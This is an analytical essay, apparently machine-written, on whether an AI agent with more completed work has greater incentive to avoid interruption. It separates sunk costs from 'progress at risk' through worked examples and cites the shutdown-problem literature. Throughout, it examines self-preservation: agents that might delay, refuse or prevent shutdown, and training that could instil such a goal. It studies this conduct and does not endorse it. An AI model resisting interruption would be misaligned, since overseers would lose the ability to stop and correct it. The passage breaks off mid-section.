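# Sunk progress and progress at risk in an AI agent's reasons to avoid interruption

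## What does it mean to say that an agent with more work behind it has more reason to avoid interruption?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal. Most agents today are language models, programs that produce text, with tools for running code, searching the web or sending messages. They may work on one request for minutes or hours, and people sometimes stop them before they finish. According to an informal claim, the more work an agent has already done, the more reason it has to avoid interruption. The claim involves two subjects that are rarely discussed together. AI safety researchers study whether a machine with a goal would let people switch it off. Economists and psychologists study *sunk costs*, which are time, effort or money that someone has already used and cannot get back.

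There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, uses the working definition of an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, the median stretch of work between a start and a stop lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users interrupted 5% of these stretches, and experienced users interrupted around 9%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself classified the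 reasons, but most of these people were clearly not interrupting because the agent was dangerous.

### Why a goal gives a reason to stay running

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless their builders counteract the tendency. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Being turned off scores very low by the robot's own standard of success because it can then play no more chess. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make the same point in *Corrigibility* about agents that maximize a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. They argue that for almost any such function, the agent can reach higher values by continuing to operate, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

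A reason of this kind is *instrumental*, meaning that staying on matters because it serves some further goal. The agent need not fear death or be attached to its own existence. An agent could in principle come to treat staying on as an end in itself, but that is a separate worry. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way training might produce it. Not every goal gives an agent an instrumental reason to stay on. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and these would have reason to seek shutdown rather than avoid it.

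The informal claim that an agent with more work behind it has more reason to avoid interruption means that the reason grows as work accumulates. The general argument for staying in operation does not establish this, because it does not refer to work already done. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the example of a chess program with a reason to avoid being switched off during a game, and the program has that reason at the first move as well as at the fortieth.

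### A ten-hour task, and three ways to interrupt it

Suppose a task is worth 100 units when finished and nothing before then. It needs ten hours of work, and each hour uses up 5 units, perhaps in computing time or fees. The units measure whatever the agent's choices are meant to promote. Ten hours is long compared with the Claude Code figures, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. The agent has now worked for eight hours, and we assume for now that two more hours are certain to complete the task.

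The effect of an interruption depends on its kind. After a *pause*, the agent resumes from where it stopped. If the user halts it at hour eight, looks over the partial results and lets it continue, two hours of work remain, as before. After a *reset*, the task continues, but the agent must redo some or all of the work. If the machine crashes at hour eight and only the files from the first five hours survive, five hours of work remain instead of two. A *cancellation* ends the task permanently. If the user withdraws the request, the 100 units never arrive.

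The everyday word "shutdown" can mean any of the three, depending on whether the agent's files survive and whether anyone starts it again. Omohundro means a cancellation, since his robot plays no more chess after it is shut down, and his argument has its full force in that case. An agent that its user switches off in the evening and restarts in the morning, with everything in place, loses only a night of working time.

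Recent work on interruptible agents is mostly about clean pauses. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 165 tasks in simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They first ran each task with an incomplete or mistaken request. Then they replayed the run and inserted a message, by default 60% of the way through, in which the user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. These messages were designed not to reset the agent or its environment, or to invalidate progress.

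After a pause, an agent might still throw away its earlier work and start over, which would have the same effect as a reset. Zou and colleagues looked for this by counting actions. In the trials with an added requirement, on tasks that a model completed both with and without the message, all six models used slightly fewer actions on average when the message came, which suggests that they did not start over. The groups are small (9 to 21 tasks per model), and the message gave the agent useful information as well as interrupting it, so the result is weak evidence about how a stop with no new information would affect progress. It does show that a person can interrupt an agent more than halfway through a task without destroying its work.

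### Two readings of the claim

Return to the agent at hour eight. Why might it have more reason to avoid interruption than it had at hour one?

One answer is that the eight hours of work are themselves a reason to continue, because the agent has put in 40 units of effort and stopping now would waste them. People do reason like this, or at least act as if they did. Scientific American's *Why It's So Hard to Junk Bad Decisions* describes sunk cost as the idea that the more someone invests in a thing, the harder it is to abandon, even when abandoning it would be in their interest. For example, a long relationship that has gone wrong is harder to leave than a short one. More strictly, the *sunk-cost effect* is a greater readiness to continue because of work already done, when everything ahead is equal. Economists usually consider it a mistake, since no choice made now can bring the spent hours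 back.

The other answer is that the eight hours have left the agent with files, partial results and a job two hours from completion, all of which an interruption could take away. On this reading, the agent's reason to avoid interruption is what it could still lose, which would matter even to an agent that looked only at the future. The work already spent goes along with that possible loss but is not itself a reason.

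Cottrell draws the contrast briefly in a May 2026 note, *Agent Sunk Costs*. He imagines a user who asks an agent a question and adds "or is that too complicated?", either before sending the question or after the agent has started work. Coherence seems to require the same verdict in both cases, and an agent that persists only to justify the tokens (small pieces of text) it has already used behaves as if it had committed the sunk-cost fallacy. But "Spent tokens are gone; partial work exists," and if changing course would destroy that work, persistence is rational. The note reports no experiment. In its terms, the *investment reading* attributes the agent's persistence to the sunk-cost fallacy, while the *asset reading* attributes it to having work worth protecting.

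The two are easy to confuse, mainly because they rise together. In the ten-hour task, each further hour adds 5 units to the work done and takes 5 units off the work remaining. Someone who saw an agent guard its work more closely at hour eight than at hour one could not tell from that alone which quantity was responsible. The same difficulty arises in research on people. Bogdanov et al. (2026) distinguish *utilization decisions*, in which earlier spending on one of several similarly attractive options tips the choice between them, from *progress decisions*, in which people put more into a course of action they have already begun when they could abandon it. An agent halfway through a task faces a progress decision, and the work it has already done has usually changed how much remains.

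Small changes to the story show how the readings differ. Suppose the agent discovers at hour eight that its files are corrupt and worthless. It has still spent the 40 units, but it has no asset left to protect. Or suppose a fresh agent takes over at hour eight with all the files intact. It has done none of the work, but an interruption that wiped the files would set it back as much as it would have set back the agent that made them.

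### What the agent stands to lose

The asset reading needs a more exact vocabulary, and four terms do most of the work.

*Spent work* is the time, effort or money that the agent has already used and cannot recover. By hour eight the agent has spent 40 units, and nothing that happens later changes that.

*Continuation value* is what the agent expects to gain from now on if nobody interrupts it, minus what it must still spend to finish. For the agent at hour eight, this is the 100 units for the finished task minus what it spends on two more hours of work. The eight hours already worked are not part of this calculation, but they are the reason only two hours remain.

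*Loss from interruption* is continuation value minus what the agent expects to gain from now on if the interruption happens. After a pause, the agent can expect almost what it expected before, so the loss is close to nothing unless the delay itself does harm. After a reset, it can still earn the 100 units but must repeat some of the hours of work. After a cancellation, it gets nothing further from this task, and if it has nothing else to gain, its loss is the whole continuation value.

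*Progress at risk* is the part of the loss from interruption that exists only because of work already done. There may be another part, since an agent that has only just begun also loses something when its user cancels a task worth doing. When the user cancels at hour eight, the progress at risk is the agent's advantage over a newcomer, who would still have all ten hours of work to do. In a reset, the whole loss is progress at risk, because an agent with no work behind it has nothing to redo.

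"Expects" and "gain" refer here to a calculation. They don't imply that the agent has hopes or regrets, or that a language model carries out the calculation. The definitions describe what a forward-looking agent with this task would have reason to do. Experiments would have to show whether any actual system behaves that way.

### A reason is not yet resistance

*Resistance* means delaying, refusing, ignoring or preventing an interruption. An agent can have a lot to lose from an interruption without resisting it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, grant that continued operation could become instrumentally valuable to a system, but deny that every capable system must therefore resist intervention. Several further conditions have to hold for a system to resist.

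A large loss from interruption gives an agent reason to resist only if it can make interruption less likely and the benefit outweighs what it gives up to do so. In a small model by Soares and colleagues, an agent with a shutdown button can give up something of value to make a press less likely. Roughly, this is worthwhile when the loss from a press, multiplied by the drop in the chance of a press, exceeds the value given up. A larger loss therefore makes more kinds of resistance worthwhile, so it matters whether the loss grows with work done.

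In the same model, designers can change the other term in the subtraction by raising the value that the agent assigns to outcomes in which someone presses the button, until it equals the value available when nobody does. The agent then loses nothing if someone presses the button, however much work it has done. But it has an incentive to prevent the press if the designers set this value too low, and to cause one if they set it too high. Soares and colleagues do not claim to have found a version that meets all their requirements.

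An agent may also have other goals that outweigh the loss. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises this objection to the usual inference from "staying on would help with a goal" to "the agent will avoid shutdown". An agent that cares about finishing its task may also care about what people want, so the inference fails unless we know how much weight each goal carries. He also distinguishes unconditional from conditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk than not eat it, but would rather drop it once its owner has asked it to. Similarly, an agent at hour eight might prefer finishing to stopping, but prefer stopping once its user has asked it to stop.

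A request to stop can also change the expected value of continuing. In Thorstad's extreme case, a human intervenes, which is a warning to the agent that continuing might lead to catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies when less is at stake. If a user cancels a report at hour eight, that is some evidence that nobody needs it any more, so an agent that works for the user's benefit should doubt that finishing is still worth 100 units.

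How far this helps depends on whether the agent has the right idea of what people want. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that aims at people's "internal satisfaction" and learns which drugs produce the most of it. They expect it to resist being turned off, even though its builders left it uncertain about what satisfies people and can tell it that they are unhappy. Thorstad replies to worries of this general kind that an agent can be imperfectly aligned and still care enough about human wishes to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That dispute is about badly mistaken goals and extreme stakes, and neither side's argument depends on how many hours of work the agent has done.

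Inferring an agent's reasons from its behavior is also unreliable. An agent that keeps working after being asked to stop may have something to lose, but it may also have missed the message or assumed that it had lower priority than an earlier instruction to finish the job.

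## Why should a forward-looking agent ignore the work it has already spent?

At hour eight of the ten-hour task, the agent has spent 40 units and can either continue or stop. If it continues, it will spend another 10 units and receive 100 for the finished task, so its total will be −40 − 10 + 100 = 50. If it stops, its total will be −40, which is 90 less than if it continues.

The −40 appears in both totals, so it cancels when the agent compares them. If the first eight hours had counted as −4, or −400, both totals would move by the same amount and the difference would still be 90. An agent that leaves spent work out of the calculation therefore makes the same choice as one that includes it. This holds even if the agent regrets the spent work, provided that work counts equally against each option it still has.

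Now suppose that at hour eight the user finds a similar report already in print, so the finished task is worth only 8 units. Continuing gives −40 − 10 + 8 = −42 and stopping gives −40, so the agent should stop. The 40 units already spent will have produced nothing, but finishing would not recover them and would add 2 units to the loss.

The same subtraction also corrects the opposite mistake, giving up when it would be better to finish. Suppose the news cuts the value to 45 instead. Continuing leaves the agent at −5 and stopping leaves it at −40, so it should finish, even though the whole task will cost 50 and return only 45. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020) gives a similar example, in which someone buys an old house to renovate and resell, and then the market falls so far that the sale cannot cover the total expense. Doody cites experiments suggesting that the money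 already spent pushes people in this position to sell the house as it is, even when they would have renovated it had it been a gift.

According to Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, the rule follows from the economic theory of opportunity cost, which defines the cost of an action as the best alternative one gives up by taking it. At hour eight, no alternative would give the agent the 40 units back, so they are not a cost of continuing.

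### Why progress counts and the bill does not

The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the argument its general form in the 1950s. The agent's *state* is everything about its present situation that affects what it can do next and what will result. Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of a best plan must be the best plan from the present state onward, however the agent reached that state. Otherwise the agent could improve the whole plan by replacing the rest with something better.

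As an equation, where V(s) is the most the agent can expect from state s onward:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + expected V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate gain or loss from taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. The agent solves the equation backward from the end. After the tenth hour, the finished task is worth 100. At hour nine, the value is 95, which is the 100 minus 5 for the remaining hour of work. At hour eight it is 90, and at the start it is 50. Stopping is worth 0 at every point, so the agent always does better to continue. The 90 at hour eight is the continuation value, and the agent calculates it without using the amount already spent.

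If the finished task is worth only 8, continuing at hour nine is worth −5 + 8 = 3, so the agent should finish. At hour eight, continuing is worth −5 + 3 = −2, so the agent should stop. If two agents received the same bad news at these hours, the one that had done more work would carry on and the other would give up. The first carries on only because it has one hour left to work instead of two, but to an observer its choice would look very much like the sunk-cost effect.

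The state includes the files because they determine how many hours of work remain, but it doesn't include the hours spent producing them, because changing only that number would leave every option and result the same. A clumsy agent might take thirty hours to produce the files that a better one produced in eight. Both would then have two hours to go and should make the same choice. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay on human and animal behavior, quotes a similar rule of thumb: "periodically pretend that you were magically teleported into your current situation." The fresh agent that takes over the files at hour eight is in that position.

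People can confuse money already spent with the progress it made, even while warning against the sunk cost fallacy. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), the psychologists Arkes and Blumer quote an executive who hoped to get nuclear plants under construction before protesters noticed. He thought nobody in their right mind would stop the industry once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational because sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions. They are right if he meant only that the money was gone. But the steel and concrete may also leave less of a plant to build, which is a good forward-looking reason to finish it.

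The argument has two premises that a critic could deny. The first is that the agent has described its state fully, so nothing else about the past affects what happens next. The second is that the value of a whole course of action is the sum of the values of its past and future parts, with neither part affecting the other's value. Doody cites the resulting rule as a *separability axiom*, under which an agent should choose at any point in a decision tree as it would if the tree began there. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, calls ignoring the tree's history *consequentialism*, using the word in a more technical sense than it has in ethics.

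### When spending has changed what lies ahead

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it is rational to consider sunk costs in a broad range of situations, because sunk costs carry information, reputation matters, and time and money are limited.

Past work can be useful as evidence about the future. If an agent expected to finish in ten hours and has nothing usable after eight, the eight hours are evidence about how hard the task is. In a 2007 version of their paper, which *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length, McAfee and colleagues point out that failing to finish with a given investment is evidence about how much more you will need. Depending on the task, that can be a reason to go on or to give up. A newcomer who read the work log would have the same evidence without having done the work, and should draw the same conclusion. The state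 should therefore include the agent's information.

The same paper also argues that a large loss suggests the project's results vary widely, and that wide variation can make it worth continuing if the agent is free to quit later. The agent at hour eight should stop if the finished task is worth 8 units. But suppose the task is worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances, and one more hour of work will reveal which. The average is still 8, but the agent can spend 5 units on the next hour, quit if the answer is 0, and otherwise spend another 5 and collect 16. On average this is worth −5 + ½ × 11 = 0.5, slightly better than stopping. The earlier loss matters here only because it changed the agent's estimate of how widely the results vary.

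Limited time works in a similar way. Suppose the agent at hour eight would gain 90 units by finishing its present task, and another task comes up that needs six hours and is worth 130 units, or 100 after costs. If the user allowed fourteen hours in all, the agent has six left and should switch. If the user allowed twelve, it has only four left, which is too few for the other task, so it should finish the present one. The agent has spent eight hours in both cases, but its choice differs because the hours remaining are part of the state.

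Reputation can be a reason to continue a project even when the project itself is worthless. The sunk-cost fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an account on which the British government privately regarded the aircraft as a commercial disaster but could not withdraw for political and legal reasons. The essay adds that at each stage the politicians and officials in charge had a personal interest in continuing. If withdrawal would have brought lawsuits or ended careers, those consequences were still in the future, and they may have mattered more to the people deciding than the taxpayers' money.

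In Doody's most extreme example, someone has bought an opera ticket that will explode if nobody uses it. Going to the opera is then rational because it prevents the explosion, and someone who had found the ticket in the street would have the same reason to go. All the cases from McAfee and colleagues have this structure. They show how hard it is to hold all future consequences equal, and an observer who overlooks a deadline or an audience may see a fallacy where there is none. But they do not refute the cancellation argument, because the spent work still cancels out once the agent has listed every future consequence.

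An agent that forgets may have a reason to consider sunk costs. In *Mnemonomics* (2011), the economists Baliga and Ely accept that rational agents without limits on information processing should ignore sunk costs, and explain the sunk-cost bias as a memory aid. Someone who has forgotten why a project looked promising, but remembers paying a great deal for it, can infer that it must have looked very promising. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its *context window*. If the early part of a long task has dropped out of that window, a note of how much work the agent has done might be one of the few remaining clues to the task's value. It would then be reasonable for the agent to use the note, though it would no longer need to if it could reread the original request.

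The philosopher Robert Nozick defended the habit of honoring sunk costs. As Doody reports the argument, people who know they have this habit can use it to resist temptation. For example, they pay for a year at the gym because they expect the payment to make them go later. Steele replied that Nozick's criticisms do not undermine the economists' doctrine. Doody traces much of the disagreement to the difference between a reason to have a disposition and a reason to act on it. The habit is useful when the buyer decides to sign up, because it makes the membership worth buying. Afterward, the money is gone whether or not the person exercises, so the payment gives no further reason to go. Exercise may still be worthwhile for its own sake, and an agent that saw this clearly would not have needed the payment to motivate it.

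### Goals that range over whole histories

Other critics argue that the worth of the past and future parts of a life or project can't simply be added, because what someone does now may change the worth of what came before.

Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) is the main statement of the view that honoring sunk costs can be rational. *The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020) describes its target as the conventional wisdom that people commonly honor sunk costs and that doing so is irrational. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) summarizes the alternative as the idea that present actions can have "redemptive value" for past ones. One of Kelly's examples, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), is a preference that other people's sacrifices for some valuable goal should not have been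 in vain. Nobody can undo the sacrifices, but a person with this preference cares whether they contributed to anything, and that still depends on what happens next.

Other philosophers apply a similar thought to a person's own life. Portmore's *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* discusses the view that achieving a goal can make someone's life go better partly by redeeming the sacrifices they made for it. On that view, someone who makes sacrifices for years to get rich gains more from success than the money. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but denies that past investments are sunk while we can still change their significance.

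Suppose the goal of the agent in the ten-hour task includes an extra penalty of half a unit for each unit of its own work that comes to nothing. At hour eight, it learns that the finished task is worth only 8. If the agent finishes, its total is −40 − 10 + 8 = −42, as before. If it stops, its total is −40 − 20 = −60, because 40 units of work have come to nothing, so it should now finish. A newcomer with the same goal that took over the same files would get −2 by finishing and 0 by stopping, so it would stop. Both agents face the same remaining hours, effort and prospects, but they choose differently because only one of them did the earlier work. This is a sunk-cost effect by the definition in the previous section, but the agent has made no mistake about how to reach its goal.

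Even a small penalty can change a close decision. Finishing would leave the agent only 2 units worse off than stopping, so a penalty of more than 0.05 per wasted unit would make it continue. If the task still had its full value of 100, the same agent would lose 110 units instead of 90 from a cancellation at hour eight.

Bellman's equation still holds after this change, but only if the state includes how much the agent has spent. His principle alone is therefore not enough to show that spent work is irrelevant. We must also assume that the agent's goal is a sum of the values of its outcomes over time. Many goals have this form, including maximizing profit, but logic doesn't require an agent's goal to have it.

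*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) defends agents whose preferences about risk do not separate in this way. In a typical illustration, a parent has one treat and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Once the coin has landed, the loser may argue that a parent who prefers tossing should toss again. The parent can reasonably answer that both children have had their chance. In Machina's terms, a risk that someone has borne is gone in the sense of having been consumed, but it can still be relevant. The economist Peter Hammond proved that an agent that always follows through on its plans and always ignores history must maximize expected utility. An agent with preferences like the parent's therefore has to give up one of these habits, and Machina would have it stop ignoring history.

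Doody's own defense starts from a puzzle about when people feel pressure to use what they have spent money on. Someone who has paid $100 for an opera ticket but would rather stay home often feels pressure to go. If a clerk had mistakenly given them the ticket in place of a $100 bill, they would have lost the same amount but would feel no such pressure. Similarly, a camper who has rented an expensive raincoat doesn't wear it in bright sunshine. Doody explains this by saying that people want to be able to tell a believable story in which their decisions turned out well. Going to the opera hides the mistake of buying the ticket, but wearing the raincoat in sunshine would draw attention to the mistake of renting it. He thinks people developed this desire because a good reputation helps them find partners to cooperate with, but that they now have it for its own sake, even when nobody is watching.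 He regards the psychological evidence as suggestive but far from conclusive.

An obvious objection is that one can make any behavior rational by inventing a desire to go with it. Doody considers someone who wants to poke himself in the eye, and tries to show that the desire for a flattering story is more reasonable, given what social creatures need. He also argues that if honoring sunk costs means giving weight to them purely for their own sake, it may well be irrational, but he doubts that anyone does it. If it includes the familiar examples, then people do it all the time and are sometimes right to. This is a good argument about the word "fallacy", but it does not tell us whether a given agent becomes harder to stop as its sunk costs grow, since an agent with a strange goal can be as hard to stop as one with a reasonable goal.

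Preferences can also be incomplete. *Choices without preferences* (2025), by the psychologists Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, drops the usual assumption that a rational agent can rank any two options or call them equal, and applies the resulting theory to the sunk-cost effect and other apparent anomalies. According to an account of the paper from IESE, a business school, people who have made a choice without a settled preference stick with it to stay internally consistent.

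For example, a person might be unable to rank an evening at the opera for $100 against a free evening at home. If they buy the ticket and then stay home, they are $100 poorer than if they had stayed home without buying it, which is worse by their own standards. If they go, the outcome is no worse than any they could have had. This gives them a reason to go, but the reason does not grow with the price. A $10 ticket would provide it just as well, and if the ticket had cost $10,000, they would presumably prefer a free evening at home, and the reason would disappear. Incomplete preferences may therefore explain why an agent keeps to a plan, but they give little support to the claim that it keeps to the plan more firmly the more it has spent.

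### What an AI agent would have to value

Doody concedes that business textbooks are right about people who mainly want to make money, because such people care only about results and costs. The same would be true of an AI agent with a single task and no stake in its own past. For the arguments about histories to apply to the agent, its goal would have to include something about the past, and its best choice would depend on what that was. The table compares three possible goals for an agent that has two hours of work left at 5 units an hour and expects 8 units for the finished task. The first column gives what the agent values, and the others give its best choice depending on how it got the files.

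| What the agent values | Spent 40 on the files | Spent 2 on the files | Took over the files from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results minus costs | stop | stop | stop |
| The same, plus 5 for finishing anything it began | finish | finish | stop |
| Results minus costs, minus half of its own work that comes to nothing | finish | stop | stop |

Developers who reward an agent for completing tasks and penalize it for the time it takes are rewarding the first goal. That goal may make an agent very persistent, but the work already spent doesn't affect its choice, because that work is the same whether the agent continues or stops. A bonus for completing tasks the agent itself began would give it a reason to treat them differently from inherited ones, but that reason would be as strong after one minute as after eight hours. Only the third goal gives the agent more reason to continue as the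 amount of work spent grows, when everything ahead is the same.

Training could reward the third goal without anyone intending it. Suppose that raters read an agent's whole *trajectory*, the sequence of its messages, actions and tool results, and mark an abandoned task more harshly the longer the agent had worked on it. The score would then depend on wasted work as well as on the result. Developers might also deliberately penalize quitting, much as Nozick's gym member pays in advance, because they want an agent that gets through tedious work. An agent trained to please its users might pick up their dislike of waste, or learn to present its work as a success. The agent still might not acquire the matching goal, since it could score well in training for other reasons. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models show the effect.

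An agent with the third goal would also behave differently before starting work. Suppose it is offered the original task, worth 100, with an even chance of learning at hour eight that the finished work would be worthless. An agent that values only results and costs expects ½ × 50 + ½ × (−40) = 5 and accepts. One that also dislikes wasted work expects ½ × 50 + ½ × (−60) = −5 and declines, because it counts the possible waste in advance. An agent that accepts such tasks as readily as any other, but then resists abandoning them, is not planning consistently for this goal.

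## How much does an interruption cost an agent, and how does that depend on work done?

Even if an agent gives no weight to spent work, an interruption may cost it more at hour eight than at hour one. A subtraction gives the amount:

loss from interruption = value if left to continue − value if interrupted

In the ten-hour task, an agent that has worked for t hours has 10 − t hours left at 5 units an hour. If it is certain to finish unless interrupted, the value of continuing is 100 − 5(10 − t), or 50 + 5t, which gives the earlier values of 50 at the start and 90 at hour eight. The value of being interrupted depends on the kind of interruption.

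| Interruption | Value if interrupted at hour eight | Loss at hour eight | Progress at risk at hour eight | Loss after t hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with everything saved | 90, minus any cost of delay | only the delay | close to 0 | only the delay |
| Reset to a checkpoint at hour six | 80 | 10 | 10 | 5(t − 6) |
| Full reset | 50 | 40 | 40 | 5t |
| Cancellation | 0 | 90 | 40 | 50 + 5t |

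A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which work can resume. If the agent has to go back to the checkpoint it saved at hour six, it repeats two hours of work, at a cost of 10 units. A full reset makes it repeat all eight hours, at a cost of 40.

The agent loses 90 if the user cancels the task. It would have lost 50 of that even if the user had cancelled in the first minute, because the task was worth 50 before anyone had worked on it. The other 40 is progress at risk, the only part that grows with work done.

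Computer scientists who study job scheduling use a similar division. *Revoke vs. Restart in Unweighted Throughput Scheduling* (He, 2025) distinguishes models in which an aborted job can continue from where it left off, can only restart from the beginning, or is lost for good. If jobs can restart, a scheduler that learns of each job only when it arrives can always finish at least half as many on time as one that knew them all in advance, but the paper proves that no fixed rule can guarantee any fraction if aborted jobs are lost. These results concern a scheduler that chooses which jobs to drop, not an agent that somebody stops, but they give some idea of how much the chance to start over can be worth.

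*Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007) includes a case missing from the table, in which a different job of the same kind replaces the one that failed. Suppose the user cancels the report and gives the agent another ten-hour task on the same terms, which it would not otherwise have received. The agent can now expect 50 units instead of nothing, so the cancellation costs it 40. The new task can make up for the old one's starting value, but not for the progress the agent had made.

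### The small cost of a pause

Even a pause that loses no progress usually takes extra time. *Priority Scheduling in the M/G/1 with Preemption Overhead* (2026) models a machine that needs time both to set a job aside and to pick it up again. If a more urgent job arrives while the machine is picking up the old one, the attempt fails and the machine must set the old job aside again. In this model, the time these steps take depends on the type of job but not on how much of it the machine has completed.

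Zou and colleagues tested agents by having a user send a new message partway through a web task. When the message added a requirement, the change in the average number of actions across all 165 tasks ranged from about one fewer to 0.8 more, depending on the model. The models also generated between 38 and 1,699 more tokens. The increase was 44% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A pause alone would probably add less work, since these agents also had to handle a new requirement.

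An agent that has done more work can lose slightly more from the delay a pause causes. Suppose its continuation value falls by 1% for each hour it has to wait. A one-hour pause then reduces that value by about 0.5 units at the start and 0.9 at hour eight.

### Progress at risk is not the same as spent work

Spent work and progress at risk are different quantities. In the ten-hour task, both equal 5t only because each hour of work shortens the job by exactly one hour and the agent would willingly redo the work if it had to.

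A reset sets the agent back by the time needed to redo the lost work, which may differ from the time the work took originally. The clumsy agent spent thirty hours, or 150 units, on files that a better one would have produced in eight. If it has learned from its mistakes and could now rebuild them in eight hours, a full reset sets it back 40 units. If most of the time went into finding the right method, and a note of that method survives, rebuilding might take three hours, or 15 units.

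The loss from a reset is also capped at the agent's continuation value. Suppose an agent has spent 80 hours and 400 units on a task that it once expected to finish in ten hours and now knows takes 82. The result is worth 100 and the last two hours will cost 10, so its continuation value is 90. After a full reset, it would face 82 hours of work costing 410 units, so it would not start again. Its value after the reset is therefore 0, and its loss is 90.

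In general, an agent that is fully reset loses either what it would lose by redoing the work or its whole continuation value, whichever is smaller. An agent that can decline to start over can treat a reset as a cancellation, so a reset is no worse for it than a cancellation. This limit would not apply to an agent whose developers had made it finish every task regardless of the loss. That agent would have to redo all 80 hours and would lose 400.

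The next table compares four agents that each have two hours of work left on a task worth 100.

| Agent | Spent work | Loss from a full reset | Loss from cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked for eight hours | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Took over the files from another agent | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Worked for thirty hours, could now redo it in eight | 150 | 40 | 90 |
| Worked for 80 hours, would need as long again | 400 | 90 | 90 |

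All four agents lose 90 if their task is cancelled, although their spent work ranges from nothing to 400 units. Progress at risk makes up 40 of that loss for the agent in the first row, since the task was worth 50 from the start. For the agent in the last row, it makes up the whole 90, because the task takes 82 hours and would not have been worth starting had that been known. It is worth finishing only because 80 of those hours are already done.

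Engineers sometimes design systems to protect a job more as it nears completion. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) deals with computers that recover from faults by restarting. A restart is most wasteful just before a job finishes, because the job's entire running time is lost. In one of the paper's designs, other jobs can interrupt a job only until it has a set amount of work left. An observer would see the job become harder to interrupt once it had done enough work. This isn't an example of the sunk-cost fallacy, because the rule exists to limit how much work a future restart could waste.

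### What saved files cannot protect

Saving the files doesn't reduce what the agent loses from a cancellation. A checkpoint only reduces the work needed to continue, and nobody continues after a cancellation. Since an unfinished report is worth nothing in this example, the agent at hour eight loses 90 units whether or not its files survive.

The files do matter if the work might continue, either because the user revives the task or because some of the material is useful in another task. If there is a 30% chance that the user revives the task, the agent can expect 0.3 × 90 = 27 units with its files and 0.3 × 50 = 15 without them.

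It may be hard to tell at the time whether an interruption is a pause or a cancellation. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored access in stages by July 1. A user with a half-finished task on one of them could not have known on the first day whether the task would ever resume. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts the episode and surveys forty laws and other instruments for governing AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies what must be preserved or when operation may resume, the details that determine an agent's loss.

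The rest of the world carries on while an agent is paused, so a long pause can make it miss a deadline. Suppose the report is due fifteen hours after the agent starts. At hour eight, the agent has seven hours left and needs two more hours of work, so a pause of up to five hours is harmless. If the pause lasts six hours, the agent misses the deadline and loses all 90 units, even if every file is intact.

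The same deadline changes how much the agent loses in a reset. After a full reset at hour four, the agent has eleven hours left and needs ten, so it loses only the 20 units spent redoing the work. At hour eight, it has seven hours left and still needs ten, so a reset amounts to a cancellation. The agent then loses 90 units instead of the 40 it would lose without a deadline. The whole 90 is progress at risk, since a newcomer with no files could no longer finish in time either. In the model from *Revoke vs. Restart*, each job similarly has a latest start time, after which it expires.

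The agent in this example has lost a *position*, meaning an advantage that depends on time or on other people. Its position is part of the state in Bellman's sense, but it isn't stored in the files. A place in a queue is also a position. If an agent has waited six hours for a shared computer and has one hour to go, losing its place during a short pause may mean waiting another seven. A partner's trust can be a position too. If an agent is negotiating with a supplier and falls silent for two days, the supplier may want to go over everything again, which resembles a reset, or may sell to somebody else, which resembles a cancellation, even if the agent has kept a full record of the conversation.

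Interruption can also leave things worse than they were before the agent started. An agent moving a company's records to a new database may have switched off the old one before the new one works. If stopping at that point would do 20 units of damage, the value if interrupted is −20, and the loss is 20 units more than the continuation value. This risk may be greatest in the middle of a task and fall to nothing at the end. In the passage Perez quotes, the European Union's AI Act requires that a stop procedure bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". The loss from being stopped at a bad moment is smaller for a system that can reach such a state quickly.

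### Tasks that pay as they go

The analysis so far assumes that a task produces value only when it is finished. An agent that answers customers' questions during a ten-hour shift instead produces value as it works. Each hour of answers is worth 10 units and costs 5, so the shift is worth 50 at the start, the same as the report.

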